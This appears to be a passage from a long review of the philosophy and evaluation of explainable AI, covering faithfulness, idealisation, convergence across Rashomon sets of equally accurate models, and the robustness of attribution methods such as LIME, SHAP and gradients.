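The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues state that ordinary predictive models represent only associations, not causal mechanisms. Laura can use her curve to estimate a pupil's maths grade from their Portuguese grade, but it cannot show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Oh and Jin exclude mere predictive regularities from what they call structure, so their argument is compatible with everything the curve establishes.

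If a real pattern in Hancox-Li's sense can be any regularity in the data, a suitable explanation of an accurate model can reveal one. Even for this, faithfulness is not enough, because the method must also be suited to answering a question about the data. The −20 for breakfast was faithful to the model, but carbohydrates had no association with diabetes.

A property descriptor describes only the population that supplied the data. Applied to the Covid-19 X-rays, it could correctly show that the markers were associated with the disease in those images. A narrow confidence interval would not show that the association holds at a new hospital, because the interval accounts only for chance differences between samples from the same population.

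A property of a predictive model can equal a causal effect in some circumstances. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a series of values, leaves the other features as they are in the data, and averages the model's outputs at each value. If the model is the best possible one and the other features are the right ones to adjust for, the plot shows the effect of changing the feature in the world. Analysts need causal knowledge to tell whether those are the right features, and Oh and Jin's argument implies that this knowledge must come from outside the model. The plot uses the same splicing that Freiesleben and colleagues reject for describing associations, but splicing can be right for estimating causal effects.

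*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) uses the history of scurvy to show why mechanisms matter. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards the cure sometimes failed because people had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody knew why these changes mattered until chemists identified vitamin C. Lind had established a cause, which is more than a predictive model usually does, but without knowing the mechanism the navy could not tell which changes would ruin the cure.

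### Whether an explanation of a black box has to be false

The argument so far has assumed that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a black box, which Rudin denies. In a passage Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the black box. Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

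This counts against surrogates that stand in for the whole model but not, as explained earlier, against narrow claims about it. Oh replies instead that a readable model is also a simplification, since it leaves out much of the world. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Rudin. A readable model that makes the decisions shows exactly how they are made, even if it describes the world poorly, while a surrogate can be wrong about both the decision process and the world.

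Páez agrees that surrogates are always false and proposes that people stop calling them explanations and instead ask whether they help someone understand a system well enough to use it successfully. For that, a surrogate only has to be "true enough". Páez also argues that nobody can give a verifiably true explanation of a deep network's output, because many settings of its weights would predict equally well and no one can check which is in use. This argument is less convincing, because a developer who has the network can read its weights, even though the data may not determine them.

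Other philosophers reply that science relies on deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats the gas particles as if they did not interact. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares this law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, that model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The government's health institute later removed the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

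Both models contain falsehoods, but the gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can check this by adding terms for the interactions and seeing that they are tiny. At high pressure these terms are no longer tiny, and physicists use another law. The nitrogen model, by contrast, distorted something that affected its answer.

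Sullivan reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher defends feature attributions as idealisations of the same kind as the gas law. On this view, LIME falsely represents a network as a linear model, but this simplifies the network and picks out the features that made a difference. Sullivan replies that an explanation can aim to do this and fail. Sullivan therefore proposes checking that the explanation has a purpose suited to the setting, that its type of idealisation serves this purpose, that it passes a test showing it distorts only what it is allowed to distort, and that its readers understand its limits.

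For idealisations like the gas law, Sullivan suggests three possible tests. Here b is the black box and e is the explanation's own model.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | e(x) = b(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | The black box gives the same decision after the removal of any combination of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant |
| Probability | One of the other tests holds with a probability above a chosen threshold |

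The made-up lender shows how elimination works. The applicant who earned £30,000 scored 44 points and needed 94. Suppose the lender blames the refusal on low income alone. Setting the debt to zero gives 64 points, setting the years at the address to zero gives 40, and doing both gives 60. The applicant is refused every time, so the explanation passes. A second applicant earns £34,000, owes £5,000 and has lived at the same address for seven years. This person scores 68 + 28 − 5 = 91 and is also refused, but would have scored 96 without the debt. Blaming low income alone now leaves out the debt, which decided the outcome.

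Common attribution methods do poorly on these tests. In a comparison Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, so it fails the map test. Sullivan knew of no experiment that measured elimination. The sufficiency test described earlier comes close, but it deletes everything the explanation left out in one step instead of trying every combination. As the fairwashing example showed, developers can also hide an important feature from LIME and SHAP. Sullivan concludes that these methods probably distort features that matter. Rudin's argument that an explanation must contain falsehoods is therefore not enough to condemn it, but defenders of the explanation still have to show that the falsehoods are harmless.

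A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model and still mislead. The lender could truthfully tell its first applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Debt counts only against people who earn less than £35,000, so the £20,000 debt would no longer matter and the score would be 90 + 4 = 94. But if the better-paid job required moving house, the applicant would lose the 4 points for a year at the same address, and the score of 90 would mean another refusal. Ignoring the link between jobs and addresses is harmless when the purpose is to understand the model, because the model ignores it too, but it can make the explanation useless as advice on how to get a loan.

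Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation idealises a model from how the model idealises the world. Fleisher's defence concerns only the explanation and the model, so Oh and Jin's argument would still apply even if that defence succeeded completely.

### From an output to an explanation

Sullivan argued in earlier work that a model's opacity matters less to understanding than the strength of the evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Boge and Mosig doubt that such evidence is enough for understanding. A great deal of evidence supports AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but its predictions do not explain why proteins fold as they do.

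On their account, a heatmap or a list of Shapley values does not usually explain the world either. It becomes useful when researchers combine it with knowledge of the field to form a hypothesis about the world. That hypothesis should make predictions that new experiments could contradict. The model's original test data are not enough, because they may share the peculiarities of the training data.

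A good experiment also distinguishes the hypothesis from its rivals. Boge and Mosig use an existing measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

power = [ P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ] / [ P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ]

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and everything already known. The measure runs from −1 to 1. The most informative experiment has a possible result that would support the hypothesis, with a score close to 1, and count against its rival, with a score close to −1.

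Two cancer studies show how an explanation of a model can fall short of telling us about the world. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images, and suspected that the regions highlighted by its activation maps were tumours. They tested this by staining the tissue samples, and the results agreed. The staining tested a claim about what the network had detected, not about how cancer works. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to identify a genetic subtype of tumour, and its heatmaps highlighted mucus-rich regions. Biologists already had a mechanism linking such regions to the subtype. The heatmaps fitted that mechanism but produced no new prediction by which to test it.

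Boge and Mosig's best example comes from pharmacology, where Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from compounds that act on only one of them. For several of the two-protein compounds, Shapley values highlighted a part of the molecule with the structure of caffeine. This suggested that the caffeine structure causes some compounds to act on both proteins. The researchers then searched the literature and found an earlier study of different molecules that contained caffeine and also acted on both proteins.

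Boge and Mosig consider this a successful test of an explanation of the world and say that it left only one reasonable explanation. That seems too strong, because a literature search can find supporting cases without revealing how many compounds lack the effect. Feldmann and colleagues' own data included a few compounds that contained caffeine but acted on only one protein, and the models misclassified almost all of them. The caffeine structure is therefore not enough to produce the effect. A better test, which Boge and Mosig suggest, would compare a large and varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a control group of compounds that do not.

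## Agreement across methods and models as a sign of a real pattern

The earlier study of caffeine-containing molecules strengthened Feldmann and colleagues' hypothesis because other researchers conducted it on other molecules. Hancox-Li builds a general argument for convergence on this kind of support. Convergence is the agreement of different methods or models on one explanation.

### Several routes to one result

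The idea that agreement is a sign of a real pattern is older than explainable AI. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that, because population models all simplify, biologists should trust the results that different models share. He wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt and other philosophers of science later developed this idea into a test for when there is good evidence that something is real.

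Hancox-Li adapts a version of robustness that philosophers first applied to theorems. A theorem is derivationally robust if people can derive it in several ways that are at least partly independent. The counterpart for explanations is convergence across methods or models.

Hancox-Li gives three reasons to value such agreement. First, if two models rest on different assumptions and give the same result, the result does not depend on whatever differs between them. Second, if a result survives small changes in the data, a small measurement error cannot have produced it. Third, a single method can fail because of one bad step, so a method with four steps that each go wrong 5% of the time goes wrong almost 19% of the time, but several independent methods can all mislead only if every one of them fails.

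Hancox-Li asks for convergence only to the extent that people care about real patterns. Someone who wants to know only what one model computes has no reason to expect a second model to agree.

Some philosophers object that agreement among theoretical derivations is not evidence, because it rests on assumptions rather than observations. Hancox-Li replies that machine-learning models are built on data. This is a fair answer, but developers usually fit all the models they compare to the same data, which affects how much evidence the models' agreement provides.

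### What happens when errors are shared

Suppose three methods are each used to decide whether a feature matters, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

Now suppose the methods share a weakness. In 10% of cases it makes all three wrong, and in the other 90% each method errs independently one time in nine. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, so someone who tested the methods separately would notice no difference.

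| | Independent errors | Half of each method's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Methods that share errors agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of a real pattern. If three methods were each wrong 20% of the time and shared all their errors, a unanimous answer would also be wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third methods would add no information.

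Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, give a small example with a known right answer. They set the target equal to the first of three features plus noise, and made the second feature highly correlated with the first. They then drew 100 subsamples from one dataset, fitted the best linear model to each, and measured importance by the average size of the Shapley values. The models consistently underestimated the importance of the first feature. Anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have been confident in a wrong answer, because all the subsamples shared the chance patterns of the one dataset.

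*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) builds its set of models by resampling one dataset, and holds that a relationship that stays the same across the whole set, such as an effect of age on anxiety, "provides strong evidence of a robust biological or psychological trend". Resampling guards against results that depend on a few unusual people, but not against a badly worded questionnaire or an unrepresentative group of participants, because every resample has the same fault.

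Hancox-Li leaves open how far equally accurate models count as independent of one another.

### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but equally believable accounts of one event. The models that are nearly as good as the best one make up the Rashomon set. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define it as:

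R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(f*) }

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all logistic regressions. L(f) is the loss, a measure of a model's average error, and f* is the model with the lowest loss. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.05, the set contains every model whose loss is at most 5% above the minimum.

To find out how much one model relies on feature j, an analyst shuffles that feature's values among the cases, so that they no longer carry any information, and measures the loss again:

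MRⱼ(f) = L(f with feature j shuffled) / L(f)

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 1.05 means that it raises the loss by 5%. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, then ask how much this number can vary among good models. Their measure, model class reliance, is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set:

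MCRⱼ = [ min MRⱼ(f), max MRⱼ(f) ] over all f in R

If the lower end of the range is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature. If the upper end is low, no good model relies on it much, and developers can drop it with little loss of performance. The range does not depend on the developer's choice of training procedure.

Finding the range means searching a whole set of models, which is hard for most types of model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does this for small decision trees, with a program that lists every tree in the set and calculates each feature's importance to each tree. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) argues that a range shows only which values are possible and doesn't estimate a feature's importance. It also reports that importance measures computed over the Rashomon set are unstable when the data change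 slightly.

A feature with low model class reliance may also still reflect a real pattern. Suppose a power company predicts demand from two thermometers on the same roof. One good model uses only the first thermometer and another uses only the second, so the reliance range for each begins at 1 and neither looks indispensable. But every good model uses at least one of them, because temperature affects demand. The models use different features, but they all depend on temperature, which both features measure. Hancox-Li suspects that the Rashomon effect often arises in a similar way, when some features can stand in for others, so that the differing explanations describe the same underlying phenomenon.

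Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud helps with such cases because it records how much each model in the set relies on every feature. For the thermometers, it would show that models relying more on one rely less on the other.

### Race and criminal history

Dong and Rudin applied this to records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models predicted whether a defendant reoffended within two years and could use six yes-or-no features: whether the defendant was under 20, was Black, was male, had a prior crime, had a juvenile crime, and currently faced a criminal charge.

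Among nearly optimal logistic regressions, reliance on prior crimes reached about 1.13, while reliance on race never went much above 1.05. Each of race, age, sex and prior crimes was left out of at least one good model, though few good models omitted prior crimes. Race and prior crimes partly substituted for each other. In the models that relied most on race, reliance on prior crimes was between about 1.025 and 1.075, well below its maximum. The models that relied most on prior crimes relied less on race. Decision trees limited to four features showed the same trade-off.

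A thought experiment by Dong and Rudin suggests how this could happen. They suppose that anyone who has committed a crime is more likely to commit another, whatever their race or age, but that young or Black offenders are more likely to be convicted. A criminal record is then an imperfect sign of past crime, and race and age help predict who has one. A good model could rely mainly on criminal record, race or age, although only past crime affects reoffending.

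Dong and Rudin were addressing a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that a linear model of COMPAS scores depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race or on proxies for it. Dong and Rudin call this inference unsound, because another model might reproduce the scores equally well without race. Their logic is right, but their experiment does not quite test it, because they modelled reoffending rather than COMPAS scores. They showed that reoffending can be predicted well without race, but not what COMPAS uses.

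Hancox-Li draws a different lesson from the same result, arguing that an analyst who picked one model in which race was unimportant and presented it as *the* explanation would misdescribe the patterns in the data.

Good models do sometimes agree on which variables matter. Dong and Rudin used a second dataset to predict whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Every nearly optimal logistic regression relied heavily on whether the driver never drinks coffee, with reliance values from 1.19 to 1.31, and none relied on whether it was sunny.

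### How far equally good models disagree

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets, and 20 larger ones on news articles. Within each dataset, the networks saw the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, and these gave almost indistinguishable outputs.

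They explained each network with plain gradients, smoothed gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. In most settings, the same method gave widely varying explanations for different networks, even on inputs the networks classified the same way. Different methods also disagreed about the same network, and no pair of methods was consistently the most or least similar across all datasets and measures.

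Taking too few samples can add to such disagreement. Several of the methods work by sampling, and some networks needed up to 12 times as many samples as others before their explanations stabilized. The default settings of a common software library were too low for many networks. Müller and colleagues raised the settings before comparing networks, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for most of the variety they found. They conclude that a researcher who uses networks to form hypotheses about the data will probably never see all the workable strategies.

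Bensmail (2026), in a study of cancer genes titled *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, traces the disagreement to a single setting. The study uses EvoXplain, a procedure that trains a model many times under equally acceptable settings and compares the resulting explanations. The models classified tissue as tumour or normal from the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the samples into training and test sets in 100 different ways and, for each split, fitted 100 logistic regressions that differed only in the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, for 10,000 models in all.

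Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Their explanations differed more. The gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models, but in none for weakly penalised models. The gene CCK was in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised models. The explanations changed gradually with the penalty rather than falling into two separate groups, and all pointed in broadly similar directions. When Bensmail split the range of penalties into three, 25 genes were regularly in the top 50 at every level.

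A search for convergence would keep those 25 genes, but it might also discard genes that have a real association with cancer. The models disagree on HMGCS2, yet this gene was less active in tumours at 24 of the 30 hospitals and other sites that supplied enough samples, and more active at only two. Studies of stained tissue from other patients had also found less of its protein in bowel tumours.

Biologists often deal with disagreement by averaging explanations over many models and reporting the top genes. Bensmail simulated this practice. The average list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest single model, but which model was closest depended on the range of penalties the simulated biologist had tried (rank correlation 0.92). For 43 of 50 simulated biologists, the list mixed genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any model they had fitted. None of the 50 lists included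 HMGCS2.

In a second test, Bensmail reconstructed a published method for finding disease markers and refitted its model to 20 resamples of the data. The closest model contained only 23 of the 50 genes on the average list, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 models. An average list can therefore look like a consensus even when no model contains all of its genes. To claim convergence, a researcher has to count how many models contain each gene and how many contain the genes together.

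### Room to choose, or a reason for suspicion

Rudin welcomes having many models that predict equally well, because one of them may be simple enough to read and experts can add their own requirements without losing accuracy. Dong and Rudin extend this to features that a model should not use. They argue that if some good models for predicting reoffending ignore race and sex, people should use one of those. The cloud would also show whether every good model relied on race.

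In the coupon data, one feature recorded whether drivers had somewhere urgent to be, but the survey had only asked people to imagine the situation, so Dong and Rudin treated the answers as unreliable. They looked for the good model that relied on this feature least. Reliance fell from 1.10 to 1.06, but most of the other features became more important and the loss rose by about 3%.

Hancox-Li sees a moral hazard in the freedom to choose among equally accurate models. An organisation that knows which explanations people like can pick the model whose explanation looks best. It might pick one that gives race little weight, even though many of the others give it a great deal. Experts cannot be relied on to prevent this, because their knowledge rarely narrows the choice to one model, and somebody at the organisation then chooses among those that remain. An explanation that does not mention race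 may also mislead people who don't realise that other features together can stand in for it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani built a black-box model that recommended whether to release defendants on bail, then generated several explanations that matched its outputs about equally well. People found the explanations that left out race and sex much more acceptable than those that included them, although all of them described the same model.

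But choosing a model is different from choosing an explanation. The explanations people read did not change how the bail model treated defendants. If a court instead adopts a readable model that does not use race, its decisions follow the published rules, and some defendants may get a different decision. What people infer from an explanation remains a problem. Hancox-Li argues that someone who takes the one explanation given for a refusal as its justification would feel misled to learn that a hundred others would have served as well.

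Publishing the range of importance for each feature would address part of this, and Hancox-Li suggests model class reliance and variable importance clouds as summaries. These would suit auditors better than applicants. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool that let people explore different explanations, but most users did not trust it. Hancox-Li therefore wants accountability to cover how an organisation developed and selected its model, as well as the final model.

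### When explanations ought to differ

Agreement is worthless if a method would have given the same explanation whatever the model did. Three programs that blame every refusal on the applicant's surname agree perfectly. Schuster and Boge's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) tries to exclude such cases with a second condition. Let A and B be two explanation methods with the same goal, and let f and g be two models:

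same model: d( A(f), B(f) ) < ε

different models: if D(f, g) > γ, then d( A(f), B(g) ) > ε′

Here d is the distance between two explanations, translated into a common format if necessary, and D is the distance between two models. The thresholds ε, ε′ and γ depend on the context. The first line requires both methods to explain a model in the same way, and the second requires different explanations when the models are sufficiently different. The surname programs meet the first condition but fail the second. Schuster and Boge also state both conditions for single predictions, and allow a weaker version in which distinct cases may occasionally share an explanation.

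Before anyone compares methods, each method should explain similar models similarly and different models differently. Schuster and Boge count the randomisation test as an application of the second requirement, since a trained network and a random one are very different models. They also cite Rudin's example of nearly identical saliency maps for two completely different predictions.

Whether two models should get similar explanations depends on how the distance between them is measured. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs, but add that some cases may need measures that account for how the models are built. The networks that Müller and colleagues trained are almost identical when compared by their outputs, so a good method should explain them similarly. But if the networks rely on different features, a method that reported this accurately would fail that requirement.

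Rawal and colleagues, whose paper used AXE to detect fairwashing, take the opposite view of such cases. They hold that explanations should differ when models reach similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, a principle they call model relativism. They criticise earlier evaluation methods that would favour the same explanation for every model in a Rashomon set. But when models use the same mechanism on real data and differ only on unrealistic inputs, explanations for real cases should be the same.

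*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives evidence that differences between models' explanations can be real. It studies policies, which are models that choose one action after another. The researchers proved by an exhaustive check that several policies behaved identically, leading from each situation to the next with the same probabilities. Saliency methods still gave the policies different attributions, and the policies began to behave differently when the researchers changed the conditions. Requiring one explanation for all of them would have hidden a difference with practical consequences.

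Model relativism and Hancox-Li's argument are compatible if they apply at separate stages. Each explanation should first be faithful to its own model, even if that makes it unlike the others. A researcher who wants to learn about the world can then look for what the faithful explanations have in common. If the explanations were made to agree at the first stage, their agreement would no longer be evidence about the world.

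Schuster and Boge present their conditions as necessary for trust, and acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual. Earlier experiments show that methods that fail the conditions are untrustworthy. Nobody has yet measured how often an explanation that meets the conditions is correct.

### A suppressor variable passes every test

A suppressor variable is a good test of the argument. In the earlier example, the features x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The target y is x₁ − 0.8x₂ plus noise with a variance of 0.1, and x₂ alone provides no information about y.

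Gradients, LIME and interventional Shapley values all assign importance to x₂ in the best model. But their agreement is no stronger evidence than the result of one method alone, because all three depend on the same coefficient, −0.8.

Agreement among models might be more informative. For a linear model with coefficients b₁ and b₂, Dong and Rudin give a formula for how much shuffling x₂ adds to the average squared error:

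added error = 2 · Cov(y, x₂) · b₂ − 2 · Cov(x₁, x₂) · b₁ · b₂

The first term is zero because x₂ and the target are uncorrelated. The second is −1.6 × b₁ × b₂, which adds 1.28 to the best model's original error of 0.1. Across the Rashomon set, which contains all linear models whose error is within 5% of the minimum, the increase ranges from about 0.98 to 1.62. A model that ignores x₂ has an error of at least 0.33, more than three times the minimum, so it is far outside the set.

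The feature x₂ is not associated with the target, yet by the standard of model class reliance it is about as important as a feature can be. All the methods and all the good models agree on its importance, and more data would only strengthen that agreement. Nothing in the agreement would show a reader that the association is missing.

The Pattern method would disagree with the others, since it gives x₂ a value of zero. Whether the methods agree therefore depends on which ones a researcher uses. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, which would justify leaving out the Pattern method. But the researcher has then decided what kind of importance to look for before checking whether the methods agree.

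A defender of convergence can reasonably reply that the dependence of y on x₂ *once x₁ is known* is itself a regularity in the data. It exists whichever model is fitted, which makes it a real pattern in Hancox-Li's sense. Hancox-Li did not claim that each feature in a convergent explanation would be associated with the target by itself, and expects some real patterns to be interactions among features. On this reading, the pattern on which the methods and models agreed is real, and the mistake was to assume that an important feature must be associated with the target by itself.

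The reply succeeds, but it limits what agreement can establish. Agreement supports the claim that the methods test, here that x₂ improves predictions made with x₁, but not a related claim that uses the same word.

A pattern that methods and models agree on may also exist only in the data. If a hospital admits only people with pneumonia or a broken leg, any patient without a broken leg must have pneumonia. Every accurate model of those patients will treat an unbroken leg as a sign of pneumonia, and every sensible explanation method will report this, even if the two conditions are unrelated in the surrounding town. Training more models on the same patients would not reveal the error, but a sample of people from the town would.

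### Several explanations of one network

Even a single network can have several explanations that all pass the same tests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a neural network has learned, often by finding a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce some behaviour by itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation. It borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value.

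In the experiments, explanations were not unique at any stage. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers also started from a candidate algorithm and looked for a part of the network that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. Several algorithms passed this test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's internal activity.

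Two different circuits can both correctly explain the same behaviour. Suppose a network has two units that each detect whether a sentence is a question, and it adds a question mark if either unit is active. Keeping only the first unit reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and so does keeping only the second. Since either unit is enough, it would be false to call one of them "the unit that detects questions". If two teams found the same unit, it might be because their search methods examined the units in the same order.

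*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses whether an explanation must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Either unit could be used to predict when a question mark appears. Control is more demanding, because if an engineer switched off one unit to stop the question marks, the other would keep producing them. The paper also mentions a framework that requires explanations to pass several complementary tests, which might rule out some candidates.

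### Whether robust interpretations tend to be faithful

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argue that a robust and reproducible interpretation should help to uncover what causes a model's behaviour. If robust interpretations are generally faithful, then different ones should share themes, even when researchers began without knowing clearly what they were looking for. In support, they cite an earlier study in which robustness worked well as a measure of faithfulness.

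This is too strong as a general rule. Guided backpropagation gave the same picture for trained and random networks, so it was very stable but unfaithful. Lee and colleagues also require an interpretation to hold up on inputs unlike the training data, but their own main example shows how heavily their standard relies on this second requirement.

In one hypothetical example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must give the doctor a gender, and it uses the masculine. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that controls the masculine form and is active whenever the sentence is about a male doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case the neuron may be harmless. Repeating the test on similar sentences supports both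 readings equally. Lee and colleagues accept that both are reproducible, and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation.

Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would separate the two readings of the neuron, because each reading predicts different activity for them. The sick patient positioned like a healthy one would do the same for the X-ray models, and changed conditions did so for the policies that had behaved identically. In each case, one well-chosen new observation is more informative than any amount of further agreement on the old data.

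Current methods are some way from meeting even the weaker standard. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods for reproducibility and give a clear pass only to probing, which trains a small classifier to read a concept from a model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders fail, partly because the concepts they find depend on the autoencoders' training text. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing harmful requests in a model's activity on chat conversations, but it did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

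## Robustness to small changes in the input

Unlike convergence, input robustness can be judged with a single method and a single model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for requiring similar inputs to receive similar explanations. The first is that an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant there. The second is that people may want to use the explanation in place of the model to predict outputs for similar inputs, which works only if those inputs would have received much the same explanation.

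Robustness also matters in practice because data contain small errors. A loan applicant has little use for a list of reasons that would have been different if a clerk had rounded their income the other way.

### Two measures of instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

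The maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a chosen distance of x. Φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate to compare methods and don't regard any particular value as ideal.

Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

S(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, for all x′ within distance r of x

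The two measures can give very different results when an explanation changes abruptly. Suppose two applicants to the made-up lender are alike except that one earns £34,990 and the other £35,010. Each owes £500, so their scores differ by only about half a point. Another £1,000 of debt would lower the first applicant's score by one point and leave the second's unchanged. The attribution for debt therefore changes by 1 while income, in thousands of pounds, changes by 0.02, a ratio of 50. For applicants whose incomes are £2 apart on either side of the cut-off, the ratio is 500, and it grows without limit as the gap closes, while maximum sensitivity stays at 1. Gradients of many neural networks jump in the same way, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues chose a measure that stays finite. Maximum sensitivity is also easy to estimate from random samples of nearby inputs.

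Neither formula contains the model's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want to compare inputs that receive nearly the same prediction, but their formula includes any neighbouring input, even one that the model classifies differently.

### Unstable explanations of stable outputs

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME, SHAP and five other attribution methods. They first used artificial data with two features. Both LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs.

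The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on standard tabular datasets. They then searched near each test case for the neighbour whose explanation differed most. They limited the search to 40 neighbours for LIME and SHAP, because these methods are slow, and to 200 for the other methods. They ran the same kind of search on 100 images of handwritten digits. Tiny changes to the images significantly affected the explanations from every method, LIME's most of all. Random noise also changed the explanations, sometimes dramatically, while the network's probability for the predicted digit barely changed.

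Their most striking example is a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for an altered copy that a person can barely tell apart from it, but the two gradient maps were very different. The search looked for the worst case and was too slow to run on more than a few photographs, so the example shows how much an explanation can change, but not how often an ordinary small change to the input would change it.

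Some of LIME's instability comes from its own random sampling. LIME draws a new random sample of altered copies of the input each time it runs, so it can give two different explanations of the same output. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that this makes LIME unstable by design. The local Lipschitz estimate magnifies this noise. If chance alone shifts an attribution by 0.01 and two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 10 even if the model treats the inputs identically. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) separate robustness to changes in the input from robustness to the method's own settings, such as the number of samples. More samples would make LIME's explanations more stable, but would not remove abrupt changes that come from the model itself.

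A less robust explanation method can still be more faithful. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on models simple enough that the correct attributions are known. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the most accurate.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that many tests penalise the explanation method for a weakness of the model. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. A good explanation of a wrong answer should differ from an explanation of the right one. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two images as similar only if the network's score for the predicted class is also similar. They train a generator to produce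 such images and measure the average change in the explanation.

Comparing explanations only between inputs with similar outputs stops a robustness test from penalising an explanation for following a change in the output. The test still treats two inputs as similar if the model reaches the same score for different reasons.

Fokkema and colleagues, whose work on recourse comes later in this section, also note that people can deliberately manipulate explanations.

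### When an explanation should change

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, observe that robustness can conflict with correctness when a model applies different logic to two similar inputs. Their example is a decision tree that sends the inputs down different branches at its first split.

Suppose such a tree first compares a blood reading with 3. Below 3, it classes patients over 60 as high-risk. At 3 or above, it classes patients with high blood pressure as high-risk, whatever their age. Two patients, both aged 70 with high blood pressure, have readings of 2.99 and 3.01, so the tree classes both as high-risk. If the first patient were 50, the classification would change, but normal blood pressure would make no difference. For the second patient, normal blood pressure would change the classification, but being 50 would make no difference.

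A faithful attribution credits age for the first patient and blood pressure for the second. Because the inputs are nearly identical and the outputs are identical, this would count as instability even under the stricter test of Kiourti and colleagues. A method that split the credit equally for both patients would pass the test but be wrong about both. Stating the whole rule would be faithful and the same for both patients, but a list with one number per feature cannot express it.

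The mastiff's gradient maps may be a similar case. A gradient map changes only when the network's slopes change. Many image networks consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, and two photographs that look the same can lie on different pieces. Both maps can be right about the slopes and still do little to explain why the network recognised a mastiff.

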